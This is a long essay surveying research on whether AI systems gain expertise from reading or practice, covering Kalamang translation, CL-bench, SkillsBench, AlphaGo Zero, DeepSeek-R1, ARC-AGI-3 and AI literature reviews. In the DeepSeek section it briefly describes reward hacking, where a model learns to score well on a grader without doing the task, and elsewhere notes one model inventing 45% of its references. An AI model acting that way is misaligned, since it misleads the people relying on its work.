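Collins and Thorne did not ask models to judge fringe papers, so their tests don't settle the matter. They asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all 18 correctly said no. They also gave 20 models a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle in which a game-show contestant chooses between boxes that hide a car or a goat. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models gave the usual advice on how to win the car, but all ten people whose answers the researchers used considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

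The comparison between people and models wasn't quite equal. Fourteen people replied, and the researchers excluded four, including one who had simply answered "yes", the same advice the models gave. The models date from April 2025, and the puzzle tests common sense rather than expert judgement. Collins and Thorne expect later models to pass because people will have discussed the puzzle online by then. If so, a pass would not show that models had become better at reasoning, and a fair test would need a new puzzle each time.

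They also weaken the contrast between Collins and a model by noting that, despite his years of conversation with physicists, he found he could not make all of their judgements himself. He attributes this to never having trained as a physicist. A model has read far more physics than Collins but has missed the conversations. Nobody has shown whether having read less or having missed the conversations is the bigger handicap.

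### A language from one book

Researchers usually can't tell what a model has read about a task, but they can choose a task that is almost absent from the internet and supply the text themselves. Tanzer and colleagues did this in 2023 with Kalamang, a language spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesia.

They gave language models material that a linguist had collected and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. As *Cartridges* (2025) describes it, the material consists of a grammar book, a word list with English definitions, and 375 Kalamang sentences with translations. One person learned the language from the same material and took the same test. The scores, on a scale called chrF, measure how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one, and 100 would be a perfect match:

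| | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person who learned from the same material | 51.6 | 57.0 |

Google reported a year later that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its context window, could translate into Kalamang about as well as the person. This looked like good evidence that a model can learn a skill from a textbook.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the book had done the work. They divided it into about 18,000 words of examples with translations and 81,000 words of grammatical explanation, then gave the parts separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model. They used chrF++, a version of the score that also takes word order into account, so their numbers are not comparable with those above:

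| What the model received | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Explanations only | 27.5 | 22.6 |
| Word list only | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| Examples only | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| Examples with word-by-word translations, neatly arranged | 32.8 | 33.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few examples chosen to match each word in the sentence | 33.4 | 38.9 |

The examples produced almost all of the benefit. Adding the explanations made no difference when the model translated into English. When it translated into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples as they appeared in it, but only 0.7 points higher than with the neatly arranged examples. It did best with about 800 words of well-chosen examples, less than a hundredth of the book's length.

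The explanations did help when the model had nothing else. Aycock and colleagues think this is because the explanations contain Kalamang words. Across all the versions, the score rose steadily with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the text. They also trained a small translation program on the example sentences, which took an hour on one processor. It came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang.

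The model could make some use of grammar in other tasks. The researchers showed it pairs of sentences, one with its words in the wrong order, and asked which was correct. It did best with the examples plus a long list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order, but this was at most three percentage points better than with the examples alone. The book's explanations were less useful than the list, perhaps because their author wrote them for linguists rather than learners.

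Aycock and colleagues also criticise the original comparison with a person. The test had only 50 short sentences in each direction, and the person may have learned from earlier test sentences while translating later ones. In Google's follow-up, the same person, who was not fluent, rated both the model's translations and his own. The study by Aycock and colleagues also has limits. Both language models they tested are from 2024, and newer ones that reason at length before answering may benefit more from the explanations. Nobody has tested how much the explanations helped the person. But the results show that a model can do much of a task after reading a textbook without learning the rules in it.

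### Learning a job from its documents

Employees often have to learn rules specific to their workplace. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do the same from documents in their context window. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents, including the laws of an invented country, the rules of new games and manuals for products that don't exist. They also wrote 1,899 tasks based on the documents, such as deciding a case under the invented laws. Without the documents, a model solved under 1% of the tasks, so pretraining alone was rarely enough to solve them.

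With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, only slightly more than the 21.2% it solved at a lower reasoning setting. Models did worse as the documents got longer.

In one task about a delivery company's drones, a user wanted to send hazardous material in gusty wind and told the model to override the safety checks with a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused and wrote a safer plan, but it left out the command the manual required for requesting permission to use the airspace. It also did not fill in which drone to send or where to send it.

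Scores this low are partly due to strict marking. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and a model must meet them all. If it met each one independently with probability *p*, it would solve half of the tasks only when

$$p^{16.6} = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.96$$

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved 22.6% of the tasks. So in a typical task, the model had learned most of what it needed but missed something that mattered. That may be good enough for some work, such as a legal draft that a lawyer can correct, but not for other work, such as flying a drone, which shouldn't take off without permission.

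The models in these tests date from late 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026), which tests newer models on other tasks, still gives 28.1% as the best reported result on CL-bench.

Results also depended on the kind of knowledge in the documents. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying legal rules and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. They did much worse at giving legal advice, where they had to weigh evidence and decide which facts of a messy situation mattered. One model scored more than 25 percentage points lower on these tasks. Models also had trouble working out a rule from data. GPT-5.1 solved 18.1% of the tasks that required this or involved a simulated environment, compared with about 24 or 25% of the other tasks.

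Text written specifically to teach a task can help much more. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied guides that specialists write for AI agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out work in many steps. Each guide gives instructions for a type of task, and some include templates or short programs. The researchers rejected guides that gave away the answer to a test task. On 87 tasks in eight fields, most of which would take a specialist one to four hours, the guides raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On one task, detecting an intruder on a computer network, the rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

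Compact and standard-length guides raised success rates by 19 to 21.5 percentage points, while comprehensive documentation raised them by only 0.7. As with Kalamang, a small amount of relevant text helped more than a complete account of the subject. The most effective guides contained details a model could not have guessed, such as the exact file format required or a quirk in a data source.

Part of the benefit comes from the programs in the guides, which a model can run without learning anything. The guides also made the context longer, and Li and colleagues did not compare them with irrelevant text of the same length. Other papers use different versions of the benchmark, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that scores are not directly comparable across versions.

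Models were poor at writing such guides for themselves. When Li and colleagues had three agents write their own guides and then use them to do the tasks, all three scored 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no guide. Some never opened what they had written, some put so much effort into the guide that they had too little left for the task, and some followed confidently worded but wrong instructions. The study notes in Lin and colleagues' experiments did help the model that wrote them, but it worked from documents that contained the facts it needed, whereas a model without such a source can only write down what it already knows.

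### Stating a rule without following it

There is now good evidence that language models, like Ryle's chess player, can have the rules for a task and still fail to apply them. Zhong and colleagues looked at 281 tasks in which GPT-5.1 had missed exactly one criterion. In about three-quarters of them, the model had broken a rule in the documents about how to do the work, such as what to check or which exact warning to print, rather than got a fact wrong.

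The model could find these rules when asked. The researchers had it list the requirements in the documents before starting, and its lists covered 94.4% of the criteria of this kind. They then had it write an answer using the list, check the answer against it, and correct any mistakes. This raised the share of tasks solved from 22.6% to 28.1%, but the model still failed nearly three-quarters of them. Some of the failures may have occurred because items on the list were vaguer than the criteria they covered, but this probably doesn't explain most of them.

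Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues found a clearer case in a simple game (*LLMs are Greedy Agents*, 2025). A model faces several buttons, each of which gives a random reward with a different average. It has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. If it settles on a good button too early, it may never find the best one.

A standard strategy gives each button a score and always presses the one with the highest. The score is the button's average payout so far plus a bonus for being little tried. In its usual form it is

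$$U = \bar{r} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

where *r̄* is the average payout, *t* the number of presses so far and *n* the number of times the player has pressed this button. Suppose that after 20 presses, one button has paid 0.5 on average over ten presses and another 0.3 over two. Their scores are about 1.3 and 2.0, so the player should press the second one, because it might be better than it looks. The bonus for a button nobody has pressed is infinite, so untried buttons always come first.

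The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized model, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and then act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time but pressed it only 21% of the time. Much more often, it pressed the best button it had tried so far, even though its own calculation favoured a new one. The paper gives this figure as 58% in one place and 64% in another.

This is close to what Ryle described, since the model had the rule and had even applied it correctly in writing. But Schmied and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models from 2024 and gave them limited room to reason. The results for GPT-5.1 suggest that a much stronger model still had the gap at the end of 2025, though it was milder and appeared on harder tasks.

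Further training narrowed the gap. Practice by trial and reward made a small model try more of the buttons. Training on text also worked when the text recorded examples of good play. Schmied and colleagues trained the small model on records of 32,000 games played with the standard strategy, 1.6 million decisions in all, and it then played about as well as the strategy itself. A description of the strategy had not made even the larger, medium-sized model follow it.

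### Where text teaches best

Programming is probably the task that text teaches best, because a program is itself text, while an article about an operation only describes what the surgeon did. A model that learns to predict code is learning to produce what a programmer produces. Public code collections also record how programs were developed, including earlier versions, bug reports, tests, and discussions of why a change was needed. Programming depends little on touch or on reading someone's face, because the computer executes the code exactly as written.

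SkillsBench provides some evidence that reading about a task can teach a model to do it. Guides raised success rates by only 11.6 percentage points in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, compared with 28.8 in natural science. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because models already know more about how to do things in fields that pretraining covers well. The evidence is weak, because there were only 5 to 16 tasks per field, and models without guides did better in natural science (42%) than in software engineering (37.6%). If pretraining had taught them more about programming, they should have done better in software engineering, unless those tasks were harder.

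Other written work has some of the same advantages. A mathematical proof is complete on the page, although mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts. Models can read many finished contracts, but the negotiations behind them are usually private, and a court may not test a clause for years. A doctor's notes contain the diagnosis and some of the reasons for it, but not everything she noticed about the patient. Tasks such as repairing a pipe or getting a new laser to work have the fewest of these advantages, because the text describes objects that the reader must handle.

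Even in programming, some of what matters is unwritten. A company's billing program may round one customer's invoices differently because of a promise a manager made on the phone years ago. A new programmer finds out by asking a colleague, or by changing the rounding and getting a complaint. A model can't learn this from any amount of public code, but one sentence in a guide would prevent the mistake.

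## How much of an AI system's skill comes from practice?

Programmers learn much of their trade by writing programs, seeing them fail and fixing them. Language models now get similar practice during post-training, so when a model writes a program that works, its skill may not come entirely from reading. Developers mostly provide this practice through reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks many times and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded.

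### Go without human games

The cleanest test of practice without reading comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo had first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started with only the rules and random weights.

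For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives every possible move *a* a probability *p* and estimates who will win, *v*. A search program then uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which usually leads to better move probabilities, *π*. After the game, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce this error (a further term, left out here, keeps the weights small):

$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

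The result *z* is 1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Reducing the first term improves the network's evaluation of positions, and reducing the second brings its move probabilities closer to those from the search. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. Even players who move at random produce a winner, so the program could learn from its first game.

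After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. It also had a better network design, so this result alone doesn't show that training without human games helped. Silver and colleagues therefore trained another network of the same design to predict expert moves in human games. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than 24 hours of training. Similarly, a language model that predicts what experts would write may not perform as well as its predictions suggest.

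A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, used the same algorithm and design but had also learned from human games and used handcrafted features.

AlphaGo Zero needed an enormous amount of practice. In its first three days, it played 27 times as many games as a person would by playing ten a day for fifty years (about 180,000). It also learned in an unusual order. It was slow to understand "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early, but it found standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not known.

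Go is also unusually easy to practise. A computer can simulate the whole game, every game has a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second. Few jobs offer practice this fast with such clear results.

### How a language model practises

A language model can't start from random weights like this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained model has about one chance in 10<sup>47</sup> of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would never have a success to learn from. Pretraining gives the model some chance of being right, and practice can then increase that chance.

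DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early and influential example. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and gave it practice in mathematics, programming and logic without first showing it any worked solutions. It called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training repeated four steps:

1. The model receives a question and writes 16 separate attempts, each with some reasoning followed by an answer.
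2. A program checks the answers. In mathematics it compares them with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. Attempts also earn a reward for using the right format.
3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse ones less likely.

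The comparison in the third step is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for one attempt and std is the standard deviation within the group. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring format. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, each of them scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it scores 3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, there is no difference between them and the model learns nothing from the question.

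The method is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same credit. If a model makes a mistake in its reasoning but still reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely too. Over millions of attempts, though, good reasoning leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of this, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question several times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors. During training, the model's answers also became longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often.

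These results are from January 2025, and newer models are much stronger, but the comparison is still useful because it measures the same model before and after practice. The model scored 15.6% after reading alone, and the rest of its final score came from practice.

### New ability or better use of an old one?

Practice may have taught DeepSeek-R1-Zero to solve new problems, or it may only have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out by giving models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, its chance of solving the problem at least once is

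$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With one attempt at each problem, models that had practised did better than the same models before practice. But as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. With 128 attempts at each problem in one set, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than the version that had practised.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

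| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average solved, one attempt | Average solved, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After practice | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The model has become far more reliable on the first problem, but it has lost the approach that occasionally solved the second.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest school-level mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They found a similar pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The original models also already gave a reasonable probability to the reasoning that the practised models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that the practised models' abilities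 came from the original models and were limited by them.

Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, let models solve problems that had been out of their reach. On this evidence, a model can gain more new ability from reading good solutions than from practising by itself, although this doesn't explain how the stronger model got its ability.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title is a reply to that of Yue and colleagues' paper, argues that reinforcement learning can do more than this. A curriculum gives a model its practice problems in a planned order. To see why that might help, suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 5% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in three million attempts, so practising on it directly would be hopeless. If practice on easier problems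 first raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the five-step problem 59% of the time.

Before the practice, the model would almost certainly have failed to solve the problem in 1,000 attempts, so the problem was outside its abilities by the measure that Yue and colleagues use. Someone could still say that the model learned nothing new, since it could already do every step. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability. People also solve hard problems mostly by combining steps they already know.

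Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time, and they think longer training and practice in richer environments might change it. The largest models they tested had 32 billion parameters, and some had practised only on standard collections of mathematics problems. A better test would find problems that a model fails in many thousands of attempts, train the model for much longer on other problems, and then check both its reasoning and its answers on the original ones. Researchers would also need to know what the model had read in pretraining, because a method that seems new might be one it had read about but rarely used.

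AlphaGo Zero shows that practice can in principle create ability, since it started as a random network with no ability to bring out. But whether practice creates ability or only brings it out matters less for expertise than it may seem, because expertise requires reliability, and Yue and colleagues agree that practice improves reliability.

### Who writes the exercises?

Practice also depends on people who write the problems and decide what counts as a good answer. Dwarkesh argues that each skill a model acquires takes the work of at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and write marking schemes. He points to companies that recruit lawyers to write realistic securities filings and office specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. The industry that supplies this material earns billions of dollars a year.

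His reason for this, which also follows from DeepSeek's method, is that a model can learn from its attempts only if some succeed, and expert examples make a first success more likely. He therefore describes reinforcement learning as a way to produce training data, in which a checking program picks out the good attempts and the model learns to predict them.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a partial exception, because it improved after pretraining without any worked solutions from experts. It still needed about 200,000 questions that a program could check, and its pretraining text probably included plenty of worked mathematics. It made about 26 attempts at each question over the whole of training, which is far fewer than the hundreds to thousands per task that Dwarkesh says models make, but more than the one or two a student might make at a textbook problem.

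The exception, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for people to use, the company first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then alternated between practice and further examples. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the main set of examples at about 800,000. Many of these were the model's own best answers, so practice was producing text for the model to learn from.

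Outside mathematics and programming, DeepSeek had no simple program to check the answers, so it trained another model to score their helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers. But too much practice against such a model can lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to score well without doing the task well. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in the final stage. The same problem would affect a model that practised legal advice, since a grader might give a confident letter a higher score than one that correctly advises a client to settle.

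Open models catch up with the best closed ones in about four months, by Dwarkesh's estimate, and he takes this speed as further evidence that such data is important. Competitors can train on a leading model's answers, but they can't easily copy its hidden technical improvements. The speed fits his argument, but shared techniques may also explain some of it. DeepSeek, for example, published its training method in detail.

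Expert-written material makes it harder to separate reading from practice. A marking scheme, for example, is a text, but a model uses it to practise. It also differs greatly from the trillions of words on which the original argument is based, because specialists wrote it to teach one task.

### Learning from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will need to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks. But they think developers have used or soon will use most of the human text that could improve a strong model, and that this text can't contain discoveries nobody has made.

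Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which in 2024 became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. It then practised by generating 100 million more, about a thousand times as many, with feedback from a proof-checking program on which ones worked.

Silver and Sutton also object to having experts judge a model's answers before anyone has tried them. If an expert scores a plan for an experiment, the model can't learn to propose plans that are better than the expert realises. They would rather have models learn from measurable results. A health assistant could learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. They compare a system that can't test its ideas against the world to one trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago, which might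 explain physical events as the work of spirits and would have no way to discover the mistake.

A new theorem can follow from old ones that are all in print, which weakens Silver and Sutton's point about discoveries. But someone still has to find the proof and check it, which takes trial and error. The larger difficulty is that real results are often slow, expensive or ambiguous. A new drug may take years to test. A patient's heart rate may improve because she changed jobs. A system that tries to lower it as far as possible could also do harm. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users adjust the goal as they go, and say that other approaches may also work.

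Dwarkesh's account is compatible with theirs, because he describes what developers pay for now and they describe what they expect to replace it. If they are right, the advantage of having read everything will shrink, because every developer can use much the same text, while a company whose systems run thousands of real experiments will have results that nobody else has.

### Games with nothing to read

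Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a model learns without any text on the subject. Its unfamiliar, turn-based games come with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. The games avoid language and require only very basic prior knowledge. People solved all 135 of them, The Decoder reported.

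The best model scored 0.50% in March 2026, a figure that reflects a scoring correction made in April. The score compares how many actions a model needs with how many a person needs, then squares the ratio, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets only about 1% for that level. A score of 0.50% therefore does not mean the model finished one game in 200. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test.

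By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% under different ones, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between turns. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long sessions so that they fit in the context window. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort:

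| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost perfectly at every level when it had access to its earlier reasoning, so most of its failures with the Standard harness probably happened because it had lost information, not because it couldn't work out the games. OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The very low scores in the spring may therefore have understated how well models could learn.

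Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that the 99.9% score depended on special software from OpenAI. This is a good reason to use the Standard score when comparing companies, but it is a weaker objection here because people playing the games can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

Astra also needed less experience of each game than people did. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here. The human players were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. Pressing a button takes little effort, so some of them may have experimented where Astra reasoned at length before acting. Still, a model trained on vast amounts of text can evidently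 learn a small, unfamiliar game from a few dozen moves.

Extra reading is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise in scores. The models that scored below 1% had already trained on enormous amounts of text, and the supply of new text grows slowly. Better memory between turns explains part of the rise. More practice on interactive tasks, possibly including games like these, may explain much of the rest. Developers could study these games from March onwards. But Astra also differs from earlier models in many other ways, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

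Good tools can help as well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three systems that reached 99 to 100% on the public games in July, before Astra's release. One of them writes a small program that imitates the game, checks it against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. The three systems' developers reported these scores themselves, and could have improved the systems by testing them on the same public games.

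ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they respond to each action immediately. A new manager who changes a team's working hours may wait months to see the effect, during which people may leave and the company's product may change.

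## Can AI systems synthesise a body of research as well as specialists?

Reviewing a research literature is the kind of expert work where reading more should help most. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, grows by about 2,700 articles a day, according to *Beyond text*. A person would need 1,350 hours to read one day's articles, assuming 6,000 words per article and Carver's studying speed of 200 words a minute. *Automating the practice of science* suggests that people can cover a few hundred articles in a review, while language models may cover thousands or even millions.

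To write a good review, a reviewer has to find the relevant papers, read them correctly, judge how much weight each deserves and draw conclusions from them as a whole. AI systems already match trained people at some of these tasks, especially extracting facts from papers they are given. They are less reliable at finding the papers and judging which ones matter.

### A literature of known size

A review is hard to test if nobody knows everything it should include. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, avoided this problem by starting from a review that people had already written. It covered the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe thunderstorms in western Europe. The plume was originally defined as a layer of warm, dry air above moist air.

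Schultz and two co-authors had published the review in 2025, after a systematic search found 102 articles containing the phrase. Only 18 discussed the plume substantially, and the other 84 mentioned it in passing. The researchers also found that meteorologists use the term for different things, which makes the topic a good test of careful reading.

The team ran the AI tools in July and August 2026 on each company's entry-level paid plan, with models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The results are recent, but they come from one topic and one run of each tool, and the 2025 review may have been in some of the models' training data.

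### Finding the papers

The researchers asked five tools to find every peer-reviewed article that contains the phrase "Spanish plume". Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents, which can operate a browser and work with files on the user's computer.

| Tool | Articles found, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Codex | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 |
| Claude Code | 15 |
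| Claude (web version) | 7 |

Together the tools found 57 articles. Gemini may have done better than the table shows, because its output gave a total of 35 articles but named only 16. Missing a passing mention may do little harm to a review, but each tool also found only 4 to 12 of the 18 substantial articles.

Much of the problem was access. When a researcher signed in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code 79. The login also got the agents past some websites that had been blocking them, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the subscriptions. For example, the American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles there, while Codex, which wasn't blocked, found 8.

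Searches also missed articles for reasons unrelated to cost. The journal *Weather* offers many of its older articles only as scanned images, so a search can't match a phrase inside them. Web of Science, a large subscription database, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. The five tools together found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

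Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, found similar gaps in a different field. They asked seven AI research agents to find the experiments behind a 2006 review of how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, found an average of 53.7% of the review's 19 sources over five runs, with a range of 37% to 74%. These scores may understate how well the agents searched, because each could list only about 20 papers and got no credit for relevant papers that the review had not used.

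Invented references were a notorious problem in earlier models but have become rarer in the best systems. Five of the seven agents invented none, but 45% of the references from Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the other two, did not exist.

AI systems do much better when a question has one definite answer somewhere in the literature. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in biology. Each answer appeared in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. PaperQA2 turned each question into search terms, ranked passages from the papers it found, and had a language model summarise what was relevant to the question in each promising passage. It could also follow citations to related papers, or search again if the first results were poor.

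Nine people who had a doctorate in biology or a related science, or were working towards one, answered subsets of the same questions. They had about a week and full internet access, and were paid for each correct answer. They got 67.7% right and PaperQA2 got 66.0%, which is effectively a tie. However, PaperQA2 declined to answer about a fifth of the questions, and 85.2% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 73.8% for the people. These figures imply that PaperQA2 gave a wrong answer to about 12% of all the questions and the people to about 24%.

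"Superhuman" overstates this result, because the people were not specialists in the topic of each question. But the result is from 2024, and it shows that a search system can find a single obscure fact about as well as a trained biologist given a week. Finding everything relevant is harder, because the system has no obvious sign that it should keep looking.

### Reading them correctly

Once a model has the papers, it can usually report what is in them. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. Each tool had to fill in a table with one row per article, including a supporting quotation. Codex and Claude Code copied every quotation word for word. NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101 quotations, and more than half of its exact quotations were not on the page it cited.

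Romanov and colleagues tested data extraction more closely. They gave seven models 18 of the calcium papers and an expert's detailed instructions, then checked seven items for each experiment, such as the temperature and the strength of binding. GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the items right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%. The researchers also found mistakes in the human dataset, including a wrong conversion factor, because nearly all the models disagreed with the supposedly correct values.

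The models' own mistakes were mostly about context. The three leading models got 97% of the binding values right, but across all seven models, only 80.7% of answers correctly identified the protein preparation used in the experiment. An accurate value can still mislead if it is attributed to the wrong kind of experiment. Some papers reported the same quantity measured by two methods, and papers from the 1980s used terms that have since changed.

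A model may also cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support. Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 write encyclopedia articles about 240 human genes, which took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 per article. Experts then checked statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which was which. The cited source failed to support 13.5% of PaperQA2's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia is a lower standard than a specialist's review, but many people rely on it.

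### Judging what a source is worth

The tools tested on the Spanish plume were much worse at telling substantial articles from passing mentions. All three correctly identified the 18 substantial articles, but Codex also classed 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude 40%. Someone who relied on Codex would believe that 84 of the 102 articles dealt substantially with the plume, when only 18 did.

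The researchers counted every departure from the human classification as an error, although that classification also involved some judgement. Differences in judgement could explain a few borderline cases, but hardly 66 out of 84. More likely, the tools treated an article's use of the term as a sign that the article was about it.

The reviews that the three tools then wrote had the same problem. Claude cited all 18 substantial articles, but only by citing 79 of the 102. Codex made 27 citations and missed five of the 18, four of them from 2020 or later.

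Developers have tried to make their systems account for a paper's standing. PaperQA2 attaches the journal and the number of citations to each passage summary, and OpenScholar, a similar system, uses citation counts when it ranks passages. These clues are useful, but even a good paper has few citations when it is new, and a paper may be famous because it is wrong. Specialists also rely on judgements they rarely write down, as Collins's physicists did when they dismissed a fringe paper.

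Some of what specialists look for is easier to state. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) asked doctors what made a summary good. The doctors wanted summaries to include the large trials that had established a treatment, the official diagnostic criteria and current guidelines. They objected to doses that researchers had tried but nobody would prescribe. A developer could put much of this into a model's instructions. Lozano and colleagues did tell their system to prefer stronger kinds of evidence, but the doctors still complained about missing references.

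### Drawing conclusions

Two experts rated the three Spanish plume reviews from 1 to 5 on several qualities, without knowing which tool had written which. Reviewer A was Schultz, who had led the original review. Reviewer B was a specialist in severe storms who had not worked on it. Their average ratings for accuracy and insight were:

| Tool | Accuracy (A) | Insight (A) | Accuracy (B) | Insight (B) |
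|---|---|---|---|---|
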